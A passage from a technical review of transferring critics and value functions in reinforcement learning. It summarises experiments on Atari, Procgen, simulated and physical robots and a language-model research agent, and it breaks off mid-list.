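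The numbers themselves also warrant caution. The random branch scored exactly 0.01 below training from scratch in all five families, and observation-only pretraining exactly 0.03 below. With five independent runs per method and standard deviations of about 0.04, these differences should vary by about 0.025 between families by chance alone. Using the same random seeds for every method could make the results more regular, but the researchers don't discuss the pattern. Some reported averages for rival methods also don't match the individual scores. For PPO, a standard algorithm trained from scratch, the five scores average 0.42, but the reported average is 0.40. The paper's checklist for fair comparisons still includes a note to verify it before reporting final results. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication, published criticism or public code.

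Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, show what separate tests can look like. Their agents learned to reach a goal on a 30-by-30 grid for 250 episodes. The researchers then changed one part of the environment and let the agents continue learning for another 150 episodes. For DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, these were the average success rates over all 400 episodes:

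| Change after episode 250 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Obstacles start to move | 0.62 |
| Different rewards for moving, hitting obstacles and reaching the goal | 0.59 |
| Agent's view shifted by one cell in both directions | 0.48 |

Of these changes, the shifted view is the closest to a misaligned input, and it did the most damage, even though the agent's actions and rewards worked as before. But the ranking depends on the learning algorithm. For PPO, the moving obstacles did the most harm, and the shifted view caused only a small drop. The ranking also depends on the size of each change, and there is no common scale for comparing a one-cell shift with a change in reward. Wibowo and colleagues compare each agent with one whose environment stayed the same, not with one that starts from scratch in the changed environment, so their results measure how much each change disrupts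 an agent, but not whether its old values are still more useful than starting from scratch.

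## Experiments with deep networks in shared state and action spaces

A critic can fail to transfer even when its inputs and actions have the same format and meaning in both environments. To predict value accurately, it may have to learn facts about the source environment that don't matter for choosing actions, such as the length of each level in a video game. A network that has trained for a long time may also be slow to learn new values.

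### What critics learn about individual levels

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the first problem with Ninja, a platform game where the goal is always to the agent's right. Two levels open with the same scene in front of different backgrounds, and the agent should move right in both. But a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other, and it receives its reward of 10 only at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the opening scene has a value of about 7.9 in the short level and 6.1 in the long one. The critic can get both values right only by recognising the level, for example from its background colour, but that colour doesn't help it predict values in a new level.

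In many agents, the actor and critic share most of a network, so features that the critic needs can also affect the choice of actions. Raileanu and Fergus tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game, then tested them on the full range of levels.

They also trained PPO agents with a shared network on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents that trained on more levels scored higher on new ones, but their value predictions had larger errors at the end of training. This is only a correlation, because more levels are harder to memorise, so the value errors would grow whether or not memorising hurts the actor.

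Separating the two networks provides better evidence. In their method, DAAC, the critic has its own network. The policy network learns to predict the advantage instead of the value, meaning how much better an action is than the policy's usual behavior. This depends less on how much of the level remains. A second version, IDAAC, also trains the policy network to remove information about which of two observations came first. These are the average scores as percentages of PPO's:

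| Method | Training levels | Full range of levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a shared network | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 145 | 152 |
| DAAC | 131 | 162 |
| IDAAC | 132 | 164 |

PPG, an earlier method, also separates the networks but still trains the policy network to predict values. It did better than DAAC on the training levels and worse on the full range of levels, as the argument implies. IDAAC's small lead over DAAC is well within the variation between runs.

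Later work supports the main idea but not every detail. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information a PPO network's features contain about which training level the agent is in. Compared with a shared network, a separate actor's features contained 20 percent less of this information and a separate critic's 35 percent more. Separate networks also beat a shared network with four times as many parameters, so the gain doesn't come from size alone.

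However, predicting the advantage made no noticeable difference in their experiments. Raileanu and Fergus had argued that separating the networks wasn't enough on its own, citing earlier tests in which agents with separate networks learned very poorly. Garcin and colleagues found instead that separation improved PPO on both training and new levels. They also found that training the actor to predict values can help if the training batches are large and varied.

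Separating the actor and critic networks may make the critic harder to reuse. It protects the actor from learning the details of each level, but the critic still learns them. DAAC's critic, for example, continued to track the time remaining in a training level of Ninja. Neither group copied a critic into a new environment, so their results explain why transfer might fail but don't measure how often it does.

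### Variants of the same Atari game

Some Atari games came with many variants designed to challenge human players. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, used 72 variants of three games (32 of Space Invaders, 24 of Breakout and 16 of Freeway). All variants of a game use the same image format and 18 actions. The researchers trained an improved version of DQN on each game's default variant for 200 million steps, then tested the network on the other variants.

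Zero-shot, the network usually scored lower than one trained on the variant itself for 200 million steps, but often far from zero. The changes that mattered most were:

- in Space Invaders, a wider cannon for the player, which is easier for enemy bombs to hit;
- in Breakout, different rules for scoring points, including a version where the ball goes through bricks instead of bouncing off them;
- in Freeway, denser traffic.

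The effect of each change also depended on which other changes were present. The wider cannon barely alters the image but makes the same position more dangerous, so visual similarity does not reliably indicate how well the old values fit.

Timed Breakout was an exception. The ball moves as in the default game, but the player has to clear one wall as fast as possible, and the screen shows the time instead of the score. Without further training, the network trained on the default game did better on the timed version than networks trained on that version, which had learned surprisingly little in 200 million steps.

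Rusu and colleagues then trained the default network on each variant for 10 million steps. In most cases it beat both the default network without this extra training and a network trained from scratch for 10 million steps. This is positive transfer when target training is short, though the comparison leaves out the 200 million steps of source training. The researchers also averaged the three best agents from a search over training settings, so their results are weak evidence of how reliable the gains are.

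The default version was often not the best source. When the agent switched at random between the three best networks from other variants, its median zero-shot score was more than 40 percent of the fully trained score in each of the three games. But finding those networks requires testing the candidates in the target variant.

### Transfer between different Atari games

Transfer between different games gives much worse results. Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, transferred networks trained on each of ten Atari games to the other nine. They copied every layer except the last, which outputs the Q-values, gave that layer random weights, and then trained the whole network on the target game. They did this with both DDQN, a variant of DQN, and DQV, which learns $V$ and $Q$ together.

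Their transfer score is the change in the area under the learning curve, divided by the area from scratch. A score of 0.5 means 50 percent more accumulated performance, and −0.5 means 50 percent less. Of the 90 pairs for each algorithm, the numbers with clear gains and losses were:

| Algorithm | Above 0.1 | Between −0.1 and 0.1 | Below −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQV | 23 | 18 | 49 |
| DDQN | 7 | 53 | 30 |

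With DQV, every source game helped in Fishing Derby, and most helped in James Bond, where transfer from Bank Heist scored 0.97. Every source hurt in Bank Heist and Pong. With DDQN, every source hurt in Bank Heist, but transfer made little difference in Fishing Derby. Transfer from Boxing to Pong hurt with DQV (−0.84) but helped with DDQN (0.94).

The results also depended on the direction of transfer. With DQV, transfer from Boxing to Fishing Derby scored 0.55, and the reverse scored −0.89. Transfer between Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist ranged from useless to very harmful, even though both are maze games.

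Tyo and Lipton (2020) found a similar dependence on the target game in an earlier, smaller experiment, reported in *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?* They copied the first two or four of a network's five layers between three Atari games. Transfer generally helped in Krull, made little difference in Berzerk and hurt in River Raid. Freezing the copied layers led to negative transfer more often than letting them train. When they froze four layers from a network trained on River Raid, the agent couldn't relearn even that game.

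### Failure to transfer to the same task

To find the cause, Sabatelli and Geurts switched to Catch, a simple game where a paddle has to catch a falling ball. They used the original game and three variants, one with a smaller paddle, one with a noisy image and one with a mirrored image. All 12 transfers between different versions had negative scores, from −0.02 to −0.49.

They then transferred each network to the version it had already learned, again with a random last layer:

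| Version of Catch | Only the last layer trains | The whole network trains |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Smaller paddle | 0.14 | −0.22 |
| Noisy image | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Mirrored image | 0.06 | −0.24 |

When only the last layer was trained, the agent reached a near-optimal policy almost immediately, so the copied features were good enough. When the whole network was trained, it learned faster at first than a network trained from scratch but performed worse in the end, even on the noisy version, where its transfer score was positive.

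Sabatelli and Geurts attribute this to a mismatch between the trained layers and the random last layer. The random layer initially produces wrong values, and correcting them can also change features that were already useful. A natural remedy would be to train the last layer alone first and then the whole network, but they don't report trying this.

This may also help explain why transfer between Atari variants went better, since Rusu and colleagues kept the last layer. But they used more similar games, a different algorithm and a shorter target budget, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't isolate the cause.

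Transfer did help in a fifth version of Catch, where the agent receives a reward only after catching five balls in a row. A network trained from scratch learned nothing, probably because it almost never received a reward, while one first trained on the original game improved. In such a task, the source values don't have to be accurate if they help the agent reach its first rewards.

### DQInit: keeping source values in a table

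Another option is to leave the new network's weights alone and store the source values separately. *Value Function Initialization for Knowledge Transfer and Jump-start in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mehimeh, 2025) does this with a method called DQInit. While a deep network learns each source task, ordinary Q-learning fills in a table for the same task, with each continuous measurement divided into 20 or 30 intervals. DQInit then combines the tables from all the source tasks into one set of values, using one of several rules, including MaxQInit and LogQInit.

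In the target, the agent blends these values with those of its new network, $Q_\theta$:

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = K(s,a)\,Q_\theta(s,a) + \big(1-K(s,a)\big)\,Q_{\text{source}}(s,a), \qquad K(s,a) = \Big(\frac{N(s,a)}{m}\Big)^p.$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in the part of the state space containing $s$. The weight $K$ starts at 0 and reaches its maximum of 1 after $m$ visits. The agent therefore still gets the full benefit of the source values in a situation it first meets late in training, which it wouldn't if they faded with time.

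The exponent $p$ controls how the source values fade. In one task, Mehimeh used $m = 100$ and $p = 10$, so the new network's weight is 0.1 percent after 50 visits, 35 percent after 90, and 100 percent after 100. In another task, with $m = 20$ and $p = 1$, the weight rises linearly and reaches 50 percent after 10 visits.

The agent can use the source values in three ways, or modes:

- **Guidance:** it chooses the action with the highest blended value.
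- **Value loss:** training also pulls the network's values toward the blended values.
- **Distillation:** training also pulls the network's policy toward the one that the source table implies.

Mehimeh tested the method on three standard control problems: driving a car out of a valley (MountainCar), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole). For each problem, the agent learned 30 source tasks and then faced 30 target tasks from a similar distribution. The tasks varied in their physics, such as the length of the pole in CartPole.

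All the rules for combining the tables improved the jumpstart. LogQInit did best in MountainCar, where the agent receives a reward only at the goal. The rules performed similarly in Acrobot. In CartPole, where the agent receives a reward at every step, UCOI did best. It uses a value between the average and the maximum of past values.

Guidance alone gave a strong start, but performance often declined later. Adding the value loss improved long-term results. Adding distillation instead of the value loss worked in MountainCar and Acrobot but did poorly in CartPole. Using all three modes together was the most stable. This combination was also more consistent than two methods that transfer policies, although one of them started better in CartPole.

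These tasks are very simple. The tables for CartPole and Acrobot divide the state into 160,000 cells, which is manageable for four measurements but not for camera images. The weight $K$ also depends only on the number of visits, not on how well the source values fit. With $m = 100$ and $p = 10$, even a badly wrong source value dominates for more than 90 visits. QAvatar's weight responds to the fit, although its error measure can be misleading.

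### Pretraining a critic in the same environment

Transfer should be easiest when the source and target are the same environment. In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) first train the actor to imitate recorded demonstrations. They then run this actor in the environment and train the critic to predict the actor's returns. So when PPO starts improving this policy, the critic already has value estimates for it.

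They compared this with pretraining only the actor, on 15 simulated robot tasks. Pretraining the critic reduced the total number of steps needed to reach a target score in 12 of them, and by 31 percent on average across all 15. The exceptions were Humanoid, HumanoidStandup and InvertedDoublePendulum. Here are two of the successes and the three exceptions:

| Task | PPO steps, actor pretrained | PPO steps, both pretrained | Extra steps to train the critic | Change in total |
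|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 190,000 | 6,000 | 49,500 | −71% |
| Ant | 190,000 | 96,000 | 1,700 | −48% |
| Humanoid | 52,000 | 52,000 | 1,000 | +2% |
| HumanoidStandup | 65,000 | 65,000 | 2,600 | +4% |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | +9% |

In the three exceptions, PPO needed the same number of steps with or without the pretrained critic, so the only drawback of pretraining was the extra training it required. Kernbach and colleagues note that the two humanoid tasks have many more input measurements than the others, but they don't know why critic pretraining failed to help there. They also tuned the amount of critic data for each task, and the totals don't include the steps used for tuning.

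This success seems to conflict with Dong and colleagues' experiments, where a pretrained Q-function helped little or not at all in the same environment. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, also found that discarding the pretrained critic usually did no harm and sometimes helped a lot. On a puzzle task, one algorithm reached a final success rate of about 0.7 with a new critic and below 0.4 with the pretrained one.

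However, before online learning began, the new critic also trained on the same recorded data, for 0.5 percent of the total training steps. The experiment therefore compares short and long training on the recorded data, and shows that longer training can give worse results.

Two differences may explain the conflict. First, Kernbach and colleagues trained their critic on new runs of the current policy, and PPO changes that policy in small steps, so the critic's values remain relevant for a while. The other two groups trained Q-functions on recorded data and then moved to a better policy. Second, those two groups kept the recorded data available during online learning, so a new critic could quickly learn much of what the pretrained one had learned. PPO discards its data after each update, so a pretrained critic is more useful there.

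Dong and colleagues also suggest that the recorded data contain too few different actions. If the policy nearly always takes the same action in a situation, the critic learns the situation's value but not how the actions compare. They trained several policies on the same demonstrations, ran them all in the environment and gave the resulting data to the online learner. This improved performance by 26 percent on average compared with pretraining the Q-function directly.

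### Loss of plasticity

An inherited critic may have wrong values, and its network may also have lost plasticity, the ability to learn new targets. This can happen, for example, in networks with units that output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. If training makes a unit's input negative in every situation, the unit always outputs zero and its incoming weights no longer receive corrections. A network with many such units has fewer that can still learn.

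Stopping source training early may not prevent plasticity loss. On two difficult simulated walking and running tasks with noisy observations, Bordne and Biedenkapp found that critics lost the most plasticity very early in training. Resetting the network periodically eventually led to a phase with almost no plasticity loss between resets. But a reset erases the values that transfer is supposed to preserve.

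It is hard to tell how much plasticity loss contributes to failed transfer. Li and colleagues found that an inherited critic's values stayed low during online training, while a new critic's rose quickly. They attribute this to a bias from the many failed attempts in the recorded data, but a network that had become slow to learn could show the same pattern. Dong and colleagues attribute failed transfer to inaccurate values, and neither group measured plasticity. In 12 of the 15 tasks that Kernbach and colleagues tested, any loss of plasticity was too small to cancel the benefit of transfer. However, their critic had trained on fixed returns, which may damage plasticity less than targets that change as the policy improves.

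Distillation could help separate the two causes. It trains a new network to reproduce the outputs of the old one, so the new network has nearly the same values without the same training history. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) proposes distillation to reduce memorisation in reinforcement-learning agents. If a distilled copy of a source critic learned the target much faster than the original, the main problem would be the network's condition. If both were equally slow, the values would be the more likely cause.

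Researchers often let the critic adjust before the actor starts to learn from it. *ADEPT* (2026) describes a robot-training method that keeps the actor fixed for 20 rounds of training while the critic learns the values for a new reward. The actor and critic have separate networks at this stage, so training the critic doesn't disturb the actor's features. Such a warm-up corrects the values for the current policy, but it can't restore plasticity that the network has already lost. In 13 of their 15 tasks, Kernbach and colleagues also needed fewer steps with their pretrained critic than with a similar warm-up for a new one.

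## Critics trained on many robot tasks

A critic trained on only one task has little opportunity to learn what tasks have in common. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, which Korniak and colleagues published in November 2026, trains a single critic on up to 144 simulated robot tasks. Without further training, such critics helped the robot pick up objects that were not in their training data. But when used as a starting point for more learning, a critic trained on 64 tasks soon did worse than one trained from scratch.

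### The critic's input and training

The robot's policy is π0.5, a large pretrained vision-language-action model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It succeeds in about 30 percent of attempts at the tasks in the main experiments. The policy plans an action chunk of 15 movements, and the robot carries out the first five before the policy plans again.

The critic is a much smaller network that never sees the images themselves. Its input has three parts:

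- the average of the policy's internal features for the current images and instruction;
- the robot's pose;
- the action chunk to be scored.

Every task uses the same robot and feature network, so the inputs and actions are aligned. The rewards are aligned too, because in every task the robot receives −1 per step until it succeeds, with a discount of 0.995. An action that leaves the robot 50 steps from success has a value of about −44, one that leaves it 100 steps away about −79, and one that never leads to success −200.

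The critic uses TD learning. A $Q$-network learns to predict the rewards over the next few steps plus the discounted $V$ of the state that follows, and a $V$-network learns to match $Q$ for the actions the robot took. The critic therefore estimates the value of the behavior that collected the data, not of the best possible behavior. In each iteration, the robot attempts every training task 20 times, and the critic then trains on all the stored attempts.

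### Best-of-N selection

The simplest way to use this critic is best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy proposes $N$ action chunks, the critic scores them, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score.

Only the ranking of the critic's scores matters, not their size. The critic can only select from actions the policy proposes, so it can't help if the policy never proposes a good grasp.

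Korniak and colleagues use 32 proposals, which takes 511 milliseconds per decision, compared with 146 for a single proposal. Eight proposals take 233 milliseconds and work almost as well, so the researchers would probably use eight on a physical robot.

### From 1 to 144 tasks

The main experiments use MolmoSpaces, a set of simulated homes. Each task is to pick up a particular object in a particular scene. The training sets contain 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks. Each set has as many objects as it has scenes per object, so the 64-task set has eight objects in eight scenes each. The researchers then tested the robot, without further training, on the training objects in eight new scenes each and on six new objects.

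They compared three methods:

| Method | What learns during training | What controls the robot in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | The policy, by imitating successful attempts | The new policy |
| Best-of-N | The critic | The original policy, with the critic choosing |
| OGPO | The critic, and a policy that learns to produce actions the critic scores highly | The new policy |

Training on a single task brought at most modest gains over the original policy in new scenes, and worse performance with new objects. As the number of tasks grew, the two critic-based methods came to outperform the original policy, by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 with new objects. Filtered fine-tuning generalised much less.

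Those two maxima are taken across both critic-based methods, and they probably belong to OGPO, which did better than best-of-N overall. OGPO doesn't use its critic in the test. Its results show that a critic trained on many tasks can teach a policy skills that generalise, but only the best-of-N results show directly how well the critic itself judges actions in a new task. On the training tasks in the multi-task runs, best-of-N scored 15 to 21 points higher than filtered fine-tuning, and OGPO scored 43 to 50 points higher.

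A critic for one task learned from 200 attempts, while the critic for 144 tasks learned from 43,200, so the main experiment can't separate the effect of more variety from that of more data. A smaller experiment compared two training sets of eight tasks each. Training on eight scenes of one object gave 6.6 points more in new scenes, and training on eight objects in one scene each gave 9.4 points more with new objects.

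Training the critic on too few objects can hurt performance. With new objects, best-of-N did worse than the original policy when the critic had trained on one or four objects, and better when it had trained on eight. Adding more scenes of a single object recovered some of the lost performance, but helped less than adding more objects.

### Which new objects benefit

The critic helped most with objects that resembled its training objects. In one test, the researchers trained critics on either a box or a spatula and then had the robot pick up a knife, which requires a grasp similar to a spatula's. The critic trained on the spatula transferred better. Filtered fine-tuning did not show this pattern.

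The largest training set was the first to include bottle-like objects, such as soap dispensers. With this set, best-of-N's success rate rose from 0.29 to 0.42 for atomizers and from 0.24 to 0.44 for wine bottles. OGPO's rate rose from 0.42 to 0.58 for atomizers but only from 0.09 to 0.12 for wine bottles, far below the original policy's rate. Updating the policy had apparently damaged its ability to grasp wine bottles, whereas the original policy could still propose good grasps for the critic to choose. Except in the knife test, the researchers identified the relevant similarities after seeing the results, so they don't have a measure that predicts which objects will benefit.

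Results were weaker on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that differ much more in their set-ups, movements and goals. A critic trained on 64 of these tasks barely improved success even on the training tasks. None of the critics improved success on 25 new tasks. Best-of-N did little harm on them, but filtered fine-tuning did a lot. Training on many tasks is therefore not enough for a critic to transfer to a new task that has little in common with them.

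### The same kind of critic as a starting point

Korniak and colleagues also tested whether a pretrained critic speeds up learning. They took a critic trained on 64 MolmoSpaces tasks, let it continue learning on new scenes or new objects, and compared it with a critic that started from random weights. Both used best-of-N selection with the same policy. The pretrained critic started well ahead, but the randomly initialized one caught up within one iteration and then overtook it in both cases.

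This is consistent with the zero-shot results, because the pretrained critic is compared with a different baseline here. At the start, the new critic's scores are arbitrary, so choosing the proposal it scores highest works about as well as choosing one at random. After one iteration, it has learned from attempts at the target tasks, which in the main experiments means 20 attempts per task and at least 10,000 critic updates. It also doesn't have to learn to recognise objects, because the policy's features already contain much of that information. What a critic learns from source tasks can therefore be better than nothing but less useful than a little data from the target tasks.

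That explains why the lead disappears, but not why the pretrained critic falls behind. The researchers suggest loss of plasticity as a possible cause but didn't test it. Another untested possibility is that the pretrained critic assigns too low a value to some good grasps, so the robot rarely tries them, as in the two-exit corridor. A new critic starts without learned values, so the robot's first attempts are more varied.

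### Transferring the features but not the critic

Another study from November 2026, *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, seems more favorable to pretraining. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) leave a pretrained policy unchanged and train a small network, the editor, to correct its movements. Each training task has its own critic, which is used to train the shared editor and isn't needed afterwards.

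The researchers trained editors on 112 LIBERO tasks and tested them on 18 others that only the original policy had trained on. The success rate rose from 23.3 percent to between 50.0 and 57.6 percent, depending on the type of editor. Variety in the training tasks was again essential. An editor trained on only two tasks succeeded in 93.5 percent of attempts at those tasks but in 1.0 percent of attempts at the 18 others. Best-of-N did not improve success on new LIBERO tasks, though that study used a different policy and different test tasks. Unlike best-of-N, an editor can produce movements that the original policy would never propose.

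They then adapted the editors to one new task at a time and compared each with an editor that started from random weights. Three target tasks, three types of editor and three runs of each combination gave 27 matched pairs. Pretraining lowered the critic's average training loss in all 27, typically by about half.

However, the critic was new in every run. Only the editor, its visual encoder and some statistics for scaling the inputs came from the source tasks. The encoder, a network that turns images into features, had learned those features from the source critics' errors. In two further tests, one run each, the researchers kept the source encoder fixed and started with a new editor. This alone lowered critic loss by 52 and 47 percent, almost as much as full pretraining. The study is evidence that features learned for predicting values in some tasks make values easier to learn in others,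 but it is not evidence that the old values are useful.

The lower loss had little effect on the final result. The three types of editor are one that outputs the whole movement, with a penalty for departing from the original policy, one that outputs a correction with the same penalty, and one that outputs a correction within fixed limits. These are the average success rates in percent at the first test after learning began, which came after 1,000 updates for the editors with a penalty and after 5,000 for the one with limits, and after all 25,000 updates:

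| Target task | Editor | Early, pretrained | Early, new | Final, pretrained | Final, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto plate | Whole movement, penalty | 98 | 49 | 97 | 98 |
| Bowl onto plate | Correction, penalty | 92 | 60 | 99 | 99 |
| Bowl onto plate | Correction, limits | 87 | 80 | 98 | 95 |
| Wine onto cabinet | Whole movement, penalty | 73 | 78 | 94 | 91 |
| Wine onto cabinet | Correction, penalty | 84 | 98 | 94 | 96 |
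| Wine onto cabinet | Correction, limits | 91 | 83 | 91 | 95 |
| Turn off stove | Whole movement, penalty | 91 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Turn off stove | Correction, penalty | 81 | 73 | 100 | 99 |
| Turn off stove | Correction, limits | 89 | 94 | 100 | 98 |

Early success was higher with pretraining in six of the nine cases, but the final results never differed by more than 4 points. Each figure averages only two or three runs, and the largest early gaps, on the bowl task, depend on one slow run for each type of editor. The tasks were easy enough for every editor to end above 90 percent, which left little room for a lasting advantage.

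### Forgetting the source tasks

After adapting to one task, the editors lost most of what they had learned about the others. Huang and colleagues tested them on 16 of the source tasks before and after adapting them to the bowl or wine task. Some runs used source replay, in which half of each training batch came from recorded attempts at those 16 tasks. The original policy succeeded in about 24 percent of attempts.

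| Editor | Before adaptation | After, without replay | After, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole movement, penalty | 89% | 23% | Not tested |
| Correction, penalty | 89% | 25% | 54% |
| Correction, limits | 87% | 5% | 21% |

Without replay, the editors ended up either no better than the original policy on the source tasks or much worse. Replay preserved some of their skill on those tasks and didn't reduce success on the new one. But the recordings covered only the 16 tasks tested, so the results don't show how the editors did on the other 96.

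The forgetting doesn't require any change in the features. When the encoder stayed fixed and only the pretrained editor kept learning, success on the source tasks still fell from 92.5 percent to about 7 percent.

Best-of-N selection avoids this problem for the policy because it leaves the policy unchanged and able to work without the critic at any time. The critic may still forget its old tasks. Neither study measured whether it still ranks actions correctly in them after adapting to a new one.

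### Pretrained critics on physical robots

The experiments so far all took place in simulation. Singh, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeQ*, tested a pretrained critic on physical two-armed robots. They first trained it on about 40,000 recorded episodes from 131 tasks, then on recordings of each target task. The policy was π0.5, trained on the same target recordings, and the critic chose among eight proposals. These are the numbers of successes in 24 trials:

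| Task | Policy alone | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging a shirt | 10 | 22 |
| Sealing a food container | 10 | 15 |
| Packing groceries | 9 | 17 |
| Taking apart Lego blocks | 5 | 10 |

Average success rose from 35 to 67 percent. The gains for the container and the Lego blocks are only about 1.5 standard errors each, but success rose in all four cases.

For the shirt task, the researchers also trained the same critic without the 131 source tasks. It achieved 8 successes, compared with 22 for the pretrained critic and 10 for the policy alone. Pretraining the critic therefore worked far better than not pretraining it, the opposite of what Korniak and colleagues found.

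The difference probably comes from how much the new critic had to learn and how much data it had. The critic in *SeeQ* is a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that had never processed robot actions. For the shirt task, it could learn only from 386 recorded episodes. Without robot pretraining, its values were about 3.5 times as sensitive to small changes in the images, which suggests that it had memorised visual details. The new critic in the simulated experiments was a small network that started with ready-made features and kept getting data from new attempts.

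A much smaller critic, trained only on the shirt recordings, succeeded in 16 of 24 trials. Pretraining added 14 successes over the matched baseline, but the whole system had only 6 more successes than this simpler alternative, a difference that could be due to chance with 24 trials each.

The benefit also depended on what the critic predicted. Singh and colleagues train theirs to predict the value of the current subtask, such as getting the hanger into a sleeve, instead of the whole task. The model first names the subtask in words and then scores the action. With the same pretraining data, a critic trained by TD learning on the whole task succeeded 12 times with the shirt and 9 times with the groceries, hardly better than the policy alone.

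One reason may be that whole-task values differ little between actions. The robot takes 60 steps per second, and the whole-task critic uses a discount of 0.9995. If success is 90 seconds away, the value is about 0.07, and an action that wastes a second lowers it by only 0.002. The subtask critic uses a discount of 0.999, so for a subtask that ends in 10 seconds, the value is 0.55 and the same delay lowers it by 0.03. Noise in the critic's scores could easily hide a difference of 0.002. The drawback of a subtask value is that it leaves out later consequences, so it doesn't fall when the robot knocks over one item while packing another.

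*SeeQ* doesn't include a test without training on the target task, so its results are evidence for source-augmented transfer, not zero-shot transfer.

### New robot bodies

There is less evidence on whether critics transfer to new robot bodies. In *H-Zero*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a walking controller on several simulated humanoid robots and then adapted it to others. On one new robot, 2,000 rounds of further training gave about the same return as 20,000 rounds from scratch, and adapted controllers also walked on physical robots. But *H-Zero* compares whole controllers, so it doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

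*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) directly tests value models that estimate a robot's progress from images and an instruction. Most of these models don't score individual actions. The test uses recordings of 15 simulated and 20 physical tasks, some with a different robot or different surroundings. Models that tracked progress well in successful attempts often responded poorly when the robot lost progress. The estimated value sometimes rose while a recording played backwards, or recovered after the robot had failed to correct a mistake. These weaknesses persisted when the robot or the surroundings changed. Testing a critic only on successful recordings can therefore hide the errors that matter most for choosing actions, because a critic has to distinguish good proposed actions from bad ones.

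## Value forecasts shared between research environments for language-model agents

Korniak and colleagues' robot tasks could share a critic because they all used the same robot and the same image features. Research projects have much less in common, since one may need physics experiments and another a new neural network. In *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) train a single critic to forecast progress in both kinds of project, with text as the common format.

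The agent has two parts, a policy and an executor. The policy is a language model that reads what the project has found so far and either writes a work order for the next investigation or ends the project. The executor, itself an agent, carries out the order and saves the results. Each investigation counts as one step, even if it involves many experiments and tool calls, and a project has at most 20 steps. The critic makes one forecast before each step.

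### Text as a shared state format

Before each decision, a fixed procedure assembles a text from the project's files. The text includes the task, the latest score, a summary of the last investigation, the remaining budget and selected evidence from earlier work. The critic receives the same text as the policy, followed by a question about how much more progress to expect. The question includes a definition of progress for that environment, the best result so far and the number of decisions left.

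The matrix in MSRL had to keep each measurement in the same slot in every environment. Text doesn't need fixed slots because words label the measurements, and the critic starts from a language model that has learned how people use terms such as "validation error". But text in a shared format can still describe the state incompletely. For example, if the procedure leaves out a decisive experiment, two projects with very different prospects can produce the same text, and the critic has to give them the same value.

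### Putting progress on one scale

The environments measure success in different units, so Samanta and colleagues convert each measure into a quality between 0 and 1:

| Environment | What the agent looks for | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| BNLearn | Which variables in a dataset cause which | Share of the empty graph's errors that the agent has removed |
| Physics Discovery | The law that governs a simulated world | $0.95/(1+\sqrt{m/v})$, where $m$ is the law's mean squared error and $v$ is the variance of the positions |
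| Symbolic regression | A formula that fits the data | Progress, on a logarithmic scale, from the initial formula's error to the limit of the computer's precision |
| HillClimbBench-CPU | A better neural-network design | Share of the gap between the supplied design's score and a perfect score that the agent has closed |

In BNLearn, for example, the agent draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Missing, extra and reversed arrows count as errors. If the empty graph has 40 errors and the agent's graph has 10, the quality is 0.75.

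The reward for a decision is the increase in the best quality so far, so a failed experiment earns zero. Rewards are not discounted, so the remaining return is the best quality at the end of the project minus the best quality now. If the best quality is 0.50 now and 0.77 at the end, the return is 0.27.

Equal gains on the common scale can differ in difficulty between environments. A gain of 0.25 in BNLearn means removing a quarter of the empty graph's errors. In symbolic regression, if the initial error is 1 and the limit is $10^{-16}$, the same gain means making the error 10,000 times smaller. So the critic still has to learn how fast quality usually rises in each environment.

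### From label probabilities to a forecast

The question to the critic offers eleven answers, labelled A to K, which stand for returns of 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. The critic doesn't have to write an answer. Samanta and colleagues take the probability that the language model assigns to each letter as its next token, rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1, and calculate the average return:

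$$V(o) = \sum_i p_i z_i,$$

where $o$ is the text, $z_i$ is the return that label $i$ stands for and $p_i$ is its rescaled probability.

Here is a forecast with invented probabilities, in which the labels from E to K have a probability of zero:

| | A (0.0) | B (0.1) | C (0.2) | D (0.3) | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Rescaled | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |

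The forecast gain is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.10. If the best quality so far is 0.50, the critic's forecast for the final quality is 0.60, although the single most likely outcome is no further progress.

The critic learns from the returns of completed projects. A return of 0.27 lies between the labels for 0.2 and 0.3, so the target assigns them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, which gives a mean of 0.27. These targets don't depend on the critic's own later forecasts, so errors can't spread from one forecast to another as they do in TD learning.

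### Leaving one environment out

To test transfer, Samanta and colleagues treated each of the four environments in turn as the target. They compared three critics, all of which started from the same language model:

- one pretrained on the other three environments;
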